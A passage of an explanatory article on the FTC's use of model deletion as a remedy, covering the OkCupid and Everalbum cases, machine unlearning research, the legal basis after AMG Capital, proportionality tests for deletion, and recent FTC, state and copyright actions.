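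A recent case shows how long data can stay with a third party. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave photos of its users to Clarifai, an AI company, which used them to train facial recognition models. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on April 7 that it had deleted the 3 million photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. If it used one until the settlement, it had benefited from the photos for more than a decade before deleting the model.

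### Replacing the model and certifying its deletion

An order like Everalbum's does not require the company to build a replacement model. If the company wants to keep offering the product, the reliable way is to train a new model from scratch on lawful data. The new weights start as random numbers, and training never adjusts them in response to the deleted photos. This works only if all the new data is lawful and the engineers do not reuse the old model's weights or labels.

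Everalbum closed its photo app in September 2020, before the settlement. It changed its name to Paravision a year later and stayed in the facial recognition business. In a compliance report that its chief executive signed under penalty of perjury on May 5, 2022, Paravision said it trained the technology it sold only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area. Those suppliers had to promise that they had obtained consent. By the company's own account, its technology still ranked among the highest in the world without the old models.

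The public can read this report because the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to release it. The agency agreed in May 2021, citing "substantial public interest" in the deletion requirement, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

Paravision addressed the deletion in one sentence of the report, writing that it had "timely submitted written statements" confirming that it had deleted what the order required. It did not say how many models it had deleted, explain how it had found and destroyed them, or mention any outside check. The earlier statements, which were due within 90 days of the order, may have contained more detail.

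A sworn report has some value because it names a person who could face prosecution for lying and gives the FTC a specific claim to test. If a former employee later produced an old model, the agency would have a strong case for penalties. But the report can't prove that no copy survives, and an honest executive could sign it without knowing about a forgotten backup.

The order let the FTC demand more records within 10 days, interview employees who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. Those powers work well for checking what a company sells, but an investigator posing as a customer would be much less likely to find an unused copy of a model on an internal server.

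### What machine unlearning offers instead

Retraining a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars, so companies have a reason to remove the influence of unwanted data from an existing model instead. In one common kind of machine unlearning, developers adjust the weights to make the model worse on the data they want to remove, while training it on other data to preserve its other abilities. This is far cheaper than retraining, but because it starts from weights that the unwanted data has already shaped, some of that influence may remain.

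Another approach is to divide the training data into, say, 10 parts, train a separate small model on each, and combine their answers. If all the unlawful photos are in one part, only that model needs retraining, at roughly a tenth of the cost. If they are spread across all 10, all 10 models need retraining and nothing is saved. The method has to be planned before training, so it would not have helped a company that had already trained one big model on everything. Alessandro Achille and colleagues discussed it among others in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2024), an early survey of ways to carry out the remedy.

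A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that even perfect removal of the data does not guarantee that a generative model will stop producing similar material, because it may have learned enough from other sources. A model that was never trained on a particular photo of a celebrity could still generate the celebrity's likeness if it was trained on other photos. Removing data is therefore a separate task from controlling outputs, and the FTC's orders concern the data used to build a model.

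Later experiments tested whether models still held information that had supposedly been removed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to language models that had learned from news articles and Harry Potter books. They then quantized the models, storing each weight with less precision to save memory. Before quantization, models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After quantization to four bits per weight, they retained 83%.

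Rounding explains much of this result. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, which changes the model's answers. If someone then rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. Methods that try not to damage the rest of the model make small changes, so rounding can undo many of them. Quantization is a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, so the information was recovered without anyone having to attack these models.

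Leaving the data out from the start seems to hold up better than suppressing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) meant to teach them the missing material, over ten times more than models protected by existing methods applied after training. The experiment concerned dangerous knowledge, not personal data, and in a deletion case the company would control the model. Still, it supports the view that retraining removes information that less intensive methods tend only to suppress.

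Unlearning also would not satisfy the plain wording of an order like Everalbum's. Even after unlearning removes the influence of a set of photos from a model, the company still developed the model partly with those photos, so the order would require the company to destroy it. The FTC could write future orders to accept unlearning, but it would then need a way to check that the unlearning had worked.

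One possible check is to compare the model's errors on the removed photos with its errors on similar photos it was not trained on. If it does noticeably better on the removed photos, it has probably retained something from them. Equal performance is less informative, because the company could have adjusted the model to pass that test. Comparing it with a model retrained without the photos would be more convincing, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining.

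The test also requires the removed photos, which the company is supposed to have destroyed. Everalbum's order offered a possible way around this by letting the company keep material at a government agency's request. The FTC could have asked the company to set aside a sealed sample for testing, though Paravision's public report mentions no such request.

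## Deciding when deletion is lawful and proportionate

Everalbum, Kurbo and Rite Aid agreed to delete models, and Cambridge Analytica did not contest the order against it. The FTC therefore never had to persuade a judge that it could impose the remedy on a company that objected. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on model deletion, and no statute or regulation set out when it was appropriate. In 2022, Khan's FTC had raised the possibility of putting a similar remedy into a regulation, but it had not done so by the time she left.

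### Legal authority after AMG Capital

The FTC can issue an order through its own administrative process, as it did with Everalbum, or ask a federal court for one under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. For decades the agency also used the section to make companies hand over money.

The Supreme Court ended that practice in April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the FTC cannot use Section 13(b) to make wrongdoers repay customers or give up past profits. The agency can still get money for consumers by other routes, but they are slower and more limited.

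AMG barred courts from ordering disgorgement under Section 13(b), so "algorithmic disgorgement" is an awkward name for model deletion. Wilf-Townsend argues that courts can still order deletion because it involves no payment and prevents future use of the model. The Supreme Court still allows that kind of forward-looking injunction. If a company had earned $5 million from an unlawful model, a court could not use Section 13(b) to take that money, but it could stop the company from using the model in future.

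This argument is probably right, though it fits some of the FTC's reasons for deletion better than others. If the agency relied on Chopra's argument about profit, the company could answer that the order was really about past gains. The FTC would be safer arguing that the model would keep causing harm.

Even a judge who accepted the FTC's authority could refuse to order deletion in a particular case. Under Section 13(b), the court weighs the interests of both sides and of the public. Unlike a private plaintiff, the FTC does not have to prove irreparable injury, meaning harm that money could not make good.

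### The case for deletion

A model can go on harming people after its training data is deleted. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages of training data from ChatGPT, and earlier work had recovered names and addresses from language models. Models can also harm people who were never in the data. A company that trained a model on stolen medical records could use it to guess which of its new customers were ill, even after paying a fine for taking the records.

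A large enough fine could in principle deter violations. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports that in August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $300 million over alleged violations of COPPA, the FTC Act and an earlier order, plus $100 million once a court lifts a consent decree against its predecessor. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and a company that has paid a fine can keep using the model, including to help train the next one.

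Deletion also spares the agency from estimating the dollar value of what the company gained. When Chopra tried to estimate this for YouTube, he had to leave out the improvement in Google's algorithm. If nearly all of a model's value comes from unlawful data, deleting the model removes roughly the right amount.

### The proportionality objection

Many models depend very little on any one source of data. Most of the FTC's orders nonetheless cover models developed "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million, or 0.000009% of the total. If using them had been unlawful, an order with this wording would still require deleting the whole model, as it would for a single 500-word blog post.

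In ordinary disgorgement, a court takes the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the plaintiff has to offer evidence for at least a reasonable estimate of that profit. Deletion, by contrast, is all or nothing, and the orders do not require anyone to show that the unlawful data made the model more valuable or more harmful.

Deleting a model can destroy far more value than the unlawfully obtained data added to it, though the difference is hard to measure. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model worth $50 million on a billion photos, a million of which (0.1%) it obtained unlawfully. If every photo contributed equally, the unlawful ones would account for $50,000, and deletion would destroy an asset worth 1,000 times as much.

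But photos do not contribute equally to a model's value. The million unlawful photos might be the only pictures of children in the dataset, and without them the model might be worth $35 million because schools would not buy it. The company's gain would then be $15 million, or 300 times the estimate based on share. If the unlawful photos were instead holiday snapshots similar to millions of lawful ones, the model might still be worth $50 million without them, and the gain would be close to zero.

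Overlapping data makes this harder still. Suppose the company also had a lawful set of children's photos, and either set alone was enough to win the schools' business. Removing just one set, lawful or unlawful, would lose the company no revenue. Some researchers divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each set adds across every possible order of adding them. The unlawful set adds $15 million if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is $7.5 million. With real datasets, an exact calculation would require training a huge number of models.

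Deletion can also cost the company less than the $50 million figure, because the company can train a replacement. If training costs $10 million and the company loses $2 million in sales, deletion costs $12 million in the snapshot case. It costs $27 million in the case where only the unlawful photos showed children, because the replacement is also worth $15 million less. In both cases, the company loses $12 million more than it gained from the unlawful photos. This excess is the cost of replacing the model, so the objection is strongest for the most expensive models.

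### The case for a bright-line rule

Supporters of deletion see its severity as an advantage. Ben Winters of EPIC and Jevan Hutson, quoted by Wilf-Townsend, argued in 2024 that deletion "helps to break the asymmetry of information and power" between enforcers and technology companies. The company has the training records and the engineers who understand them. If the remedy depended on how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, the company would have a strong incentive to argue that it contributed almost nothing, and the FTC would have to pay experts to argue otherwise. Khan preferred simple, bright-line remedies partly to avoid such disputes.

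Some excess can also make up for violations that the FTC never catches, as Wilf-Townsend accepts. But the excess under a deletion order depends on the cost of the model, which has no particular connection to the harm or the odds of detection.

Private lawsuits make this worse. A writer with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than the writer's loss. An agency can choose not to seek deletion when it would be excessive, and Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's own uses of it had been plausibly reasonable. The objection is therefore mostly a warning about future cases, but it is serious because a rule that works only when enforcers choose their cases well gives judges little guidance.

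### A proposed test

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a court first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. If not, the court could still order deletion after considering the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the alternatives.

A company that knowingly broke the law would have a weaker claim to keep its model than one that relied on a supplier's honest mistake. The FTC's orders have not always followed this principle. The agency alleged that Amazon repeatedly discovered it was not deleting Alexa users' location data and repeatedly failed to fix the problem, but the Alexa order let Amazon keep its existing models.

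To weigh hardship, Wilf-Townsend borrows from cases about buildings that extend slightly onto a neighbor's land. Courts usually let the building stand and award the neighbor money if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the boundary. But they start out favoring removal, because the builder trespassed. The same approach would require the AI company to show that deletion was excessive, which would partly answer the supporters' concern about who holds the evidence.

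The court would also consider those outside the case, such as hospitals that rely on the model or people whose private information it might reveal. It might then order something narrower than deletion, such as filters that block certain outputs, further training to change the model's behavior, or a fee each time the model reproduced protected material. A judge would have to supervise the filters and further training, which can fail, especially against determined users. Wilf-Townsend concedes that deletion may sometimes be better simply because it is easier to administer.

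An agency such as the FTC has more reason than a private plaintiff to be sure beforehand that destroying a model is worthwhile. A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can agree not to enforce it in return for payment, so the model will probably survive if it is worth more to its owner than its deletion is worth to the plaintiff. The FTC could hardly make the same deal, because it would be taking a share of the proceeds of lawbreaking.

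### Applying the test

Everalbum is a fairly easy case. It combined its users' photos with public datasets that competitors could also get, so much of the model's commercial value probably came from the photos. The company had also misled users about how it used their photos, and an output filter would not have undone that. The company's later success without the old models suggests that it could bear the deletion. It might also mean that the photos had contributed less than they seemed to, which is hard to judge without knowing what the replacement cost.

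For a large general-purpose model, the test would usually favor the developer. Suppose the developer had unlawfully included one novel in the training data. The novel would account for a tiny part of the model's value, retraining could cost tens of millions of dollars, and many businesses might depend on the model. A filter that stopped the model from reproducing long passages would prevent much of the author's continuing injury. If the developer had already published the weights, deletion would not remove the copies others had downloaded.

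The answer could change if the developer had knowingly taken millions of books, or if the model revealed people's medical histories and no filter could reliably prevent it. If a company further trained a lawful general model on stolen patient records, a court could order it to delete the resulting version but let it keep the original.

A weakness of the test is that it favors developers with more data. The more data a developer collects, the less any one person's data contributes, and the easier it is to argue that deletion would be excessive. Wilf-Townsend suggests lawsuits on behalf of many people, so that a court could consider their combined interests. That may work for authors with a common claim, but it would be harder for people who do not know their data was used.

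Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, examines whom deletion harms in her forthcoming article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Lee, 2026). According to *When Algorithms Harm*, a summary of her argument by the compliance company Captain Compliance, deletion can hurt developers out of proportion to their part in the harm and disrupt many applications built on one model, while the people who collected the data or decided how to use the system may escape the consequences. This criticism fits the Rite Aid case well. The company's worst alleged failures were in how it chose pictures, trained employees and handled alerts, and deleting a vendor's model would have corrected none of them.

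Other recent work also favors remedies that match the particular harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) reviews nearly 100 past remedies, including FTC consent decrees, to help courts and litigators design enforceable ones for social media and AI chatbots.

### The FTC since January 2025

Under Andrew Ferguson, who succeeded Khan as chair in January 2025, the FTC has continued to order companies to delete data in some cases. A 2025 settlement required a toy robot maker to delete personal information it had collected in violation of COPPA, as Alston & Bird (2025) reported. In June 2026 the agency ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

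The deletion clause in the FTC's order against General Motors does not name models, unlike the one in X-Mode's order. Khan's FTC proposed the settlement in January 2025 over the sale of drivers' location and driving records, and Ferguson's FTC made it final a year later "without modification", as it told commenters (FTC, 2026). The *Decision and Order* gives GM 180 days to delete the driver data it had kept, unless it gets the drivers' consent or an exception applies. The data includes records "generated algorithmically", such as a record of hard braking that software inferred from sensor readings. GM can also keep data it needs for research or for developing products, though not for marketing. Khan's FTC negotiated these terms, so Ferguson's is not solely responsible for leaving models out.

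The OkCupid case is better evidence of what changed. Like Everalbum, it involved photos that a company had allegedly misused to develop facial recognition. Reuters reported that Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos in 2014, writing that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the agency sought under Section 13(b), prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle data, but it does not require anyone to delete photos or models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* described the case as the first Section 5 privacy action of Ferguson's tenure.

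Clarifai deleted the photos and models, although the settlement did not require it to. OkCupid could not have deleted Clarifai's models itself, but the FTC could have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete them, as it had required Rite Aid to ask its vendors. Representative Trahan said the agency "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesman called the issue "completely baseless" and said Democrats had manufactured it.

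The agency's $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney did not require data deletion either, according to Law360. On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Meador said that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". That standard is compatible with deleting a model that continues to cause harm, but it makes deletion harder to justify as a routine penalty. The FTC seems to have sharply narrowed its use of model deletion without formally giving it up.

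It also appears not to have reopened any of Khan's model deletion orders. The AI order it did set aside, in December 2025, was against Rytr, a writing assistant. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* explains that the order banned Rytr from offering a tool that generated customer reviews. The order was not based on how the company had trained a model. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC concluded that the original complaint had not alleged a valid violation of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation for no public benefit. Everalbum would have trouble using the first argument, since the complaint against it alleged that it had deceived its own users. Reopening an order also would not restore models that a company had already destroyed.

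### States and copyright owners

Texas asked for model deletion in a lawsuit accusing Meta of collecting biometric data unlawfully. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, so no judge decided whether the state was entitled to deletion. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. That request concerns how OpenAI develops models in the future, regardless of the data used to train them.

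Copyright owners can rely on a more specific law, the Copyright Act, under which courts "may" order the destruction of items used to make infringing copies. Those items could include a model that reproduces its training data. The New York Times relied on this provision when it sued OpenAI in 2023, asking the court to order the destruction of every language model built with its articles and the training data that contained them. By early 2024, four of 16 copyright complaints over generative AI had explicitly asked for models to be destroyed, according to a count by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson that Wilf-Townsend cites.

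Because the law uses the word "may", a court would still weigh the hardships and the public interest, and a copyright owner, unlike the FTC, would have to prove irreparable injury. In the largest settlement so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading their books from pirate libraries and to destroy the downloaded files, but it did not have to delete any model.
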